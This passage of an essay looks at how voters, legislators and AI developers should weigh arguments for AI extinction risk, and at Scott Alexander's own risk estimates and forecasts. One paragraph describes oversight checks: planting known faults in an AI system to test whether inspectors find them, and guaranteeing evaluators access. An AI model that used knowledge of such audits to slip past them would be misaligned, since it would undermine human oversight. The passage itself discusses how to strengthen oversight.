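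The arrangement needs enough investigators, a way for everyone else to learn what they find, and some protection for people who raise false alarms. It partly failed over Covid, when Piper softened her public warnings, and failed completely on the queen's island. It is also slow. Velikovsky's readers lost little by waiting for archaeologists to respond, but the investigators of AI may have only a few years.

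The stance doesn't suit legislators. A voter who declines to form a view about superintelligence leaves the decision to others, whereas a legislature that declines to act has decided to let developers continue as they are. Few legislators can judge the extinction argument themselves, but they can pay people to investigate it, and they control whether those people feel safe reporting what they find.

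Mowshowitz has advice for the queen that they could use. She should reward warnings that were reasonable given the evidence, even if nothing happened. She should work out how often an honest institute would raise the alarm, and get suspicious if many years pass without an alarm. She could have three departments that never talk to each other, and punish the third if only two notice a problem. She could secretly dump something that smells strange beside the volcano and see who reports it. A government could similarly plant a known fault in an AI system and check whether its inspectors find it. It could also guarantee the inspectors access, so that a company couldn't veto an unfavourable review, as Anthropic could have done with METR's in October.

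AI developers have even less claim to the excuse. The stance is for people who know little about a field, and developers know this one as well as anyone. If they say that nobody can judge arguments about superintelligence, they can't rely on their own arguments that it will be safe. They also have a reason to set the threshold for acting too high. If a company counts only its own loss, say 10 instead of 1,000, then the precaution with a cost of 1 that removes a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 1 / (0.1 × 10), or 100%, so the company would never take it.

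Some leading developers acknowledge the danger. *Existential Risk* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that real danger is considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. A comment on *The title is reasonable* complains that people who believe they are locked in a suicidal race should be begging the world to stop it, and adds that they could do so without contradiction while still racing. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies came closer to this when they asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing down.

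### Alexander's own view

Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Book Review*, 2025). According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of the book, he recommended it to general readers but was much less certain of its main premise than Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it. That fits the one-in-five to one-in-three chance of extinction that Pinker attributes to him, which is far below the estimate from MIRI's leaders.

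Alexander's forecasts of AI progress also allow for the possibility that he has misjudged the subject. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes the chance of a date after 2045 partly to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". He also allows for the rule that nothing ever happens, which he admits to applying naively, and for the views of some smart people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. He adjusts for his own fallibility and other people's opinions, but the arguments still move him, as they would not move someone with full epistemic learned helplessness about AI.

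His view of AI fits the 2013 essay, which exempts fields he knows well, but he decides for himself which fields those are. He suggested then that clever engineers fall for terrorism because believing an argument has never badly hurt them. A critic could say that he likewise trusts arguments about AI because he has never had to retract a belief about it. The early success of his collaborator Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts only partly answers this criticism, since they were about what AI can do.

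Readers who can't judge Alexander's arguments about AI have no reason to adopt his estimate, but his writing about caution is still useful to them. Agreeing with him about masks, epidemics or drug doses only requires accepting that a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe is worth taking precautions against, not accepting a long argument for an extreme conclusion. People who have set the extinction argument aside can accept that too.
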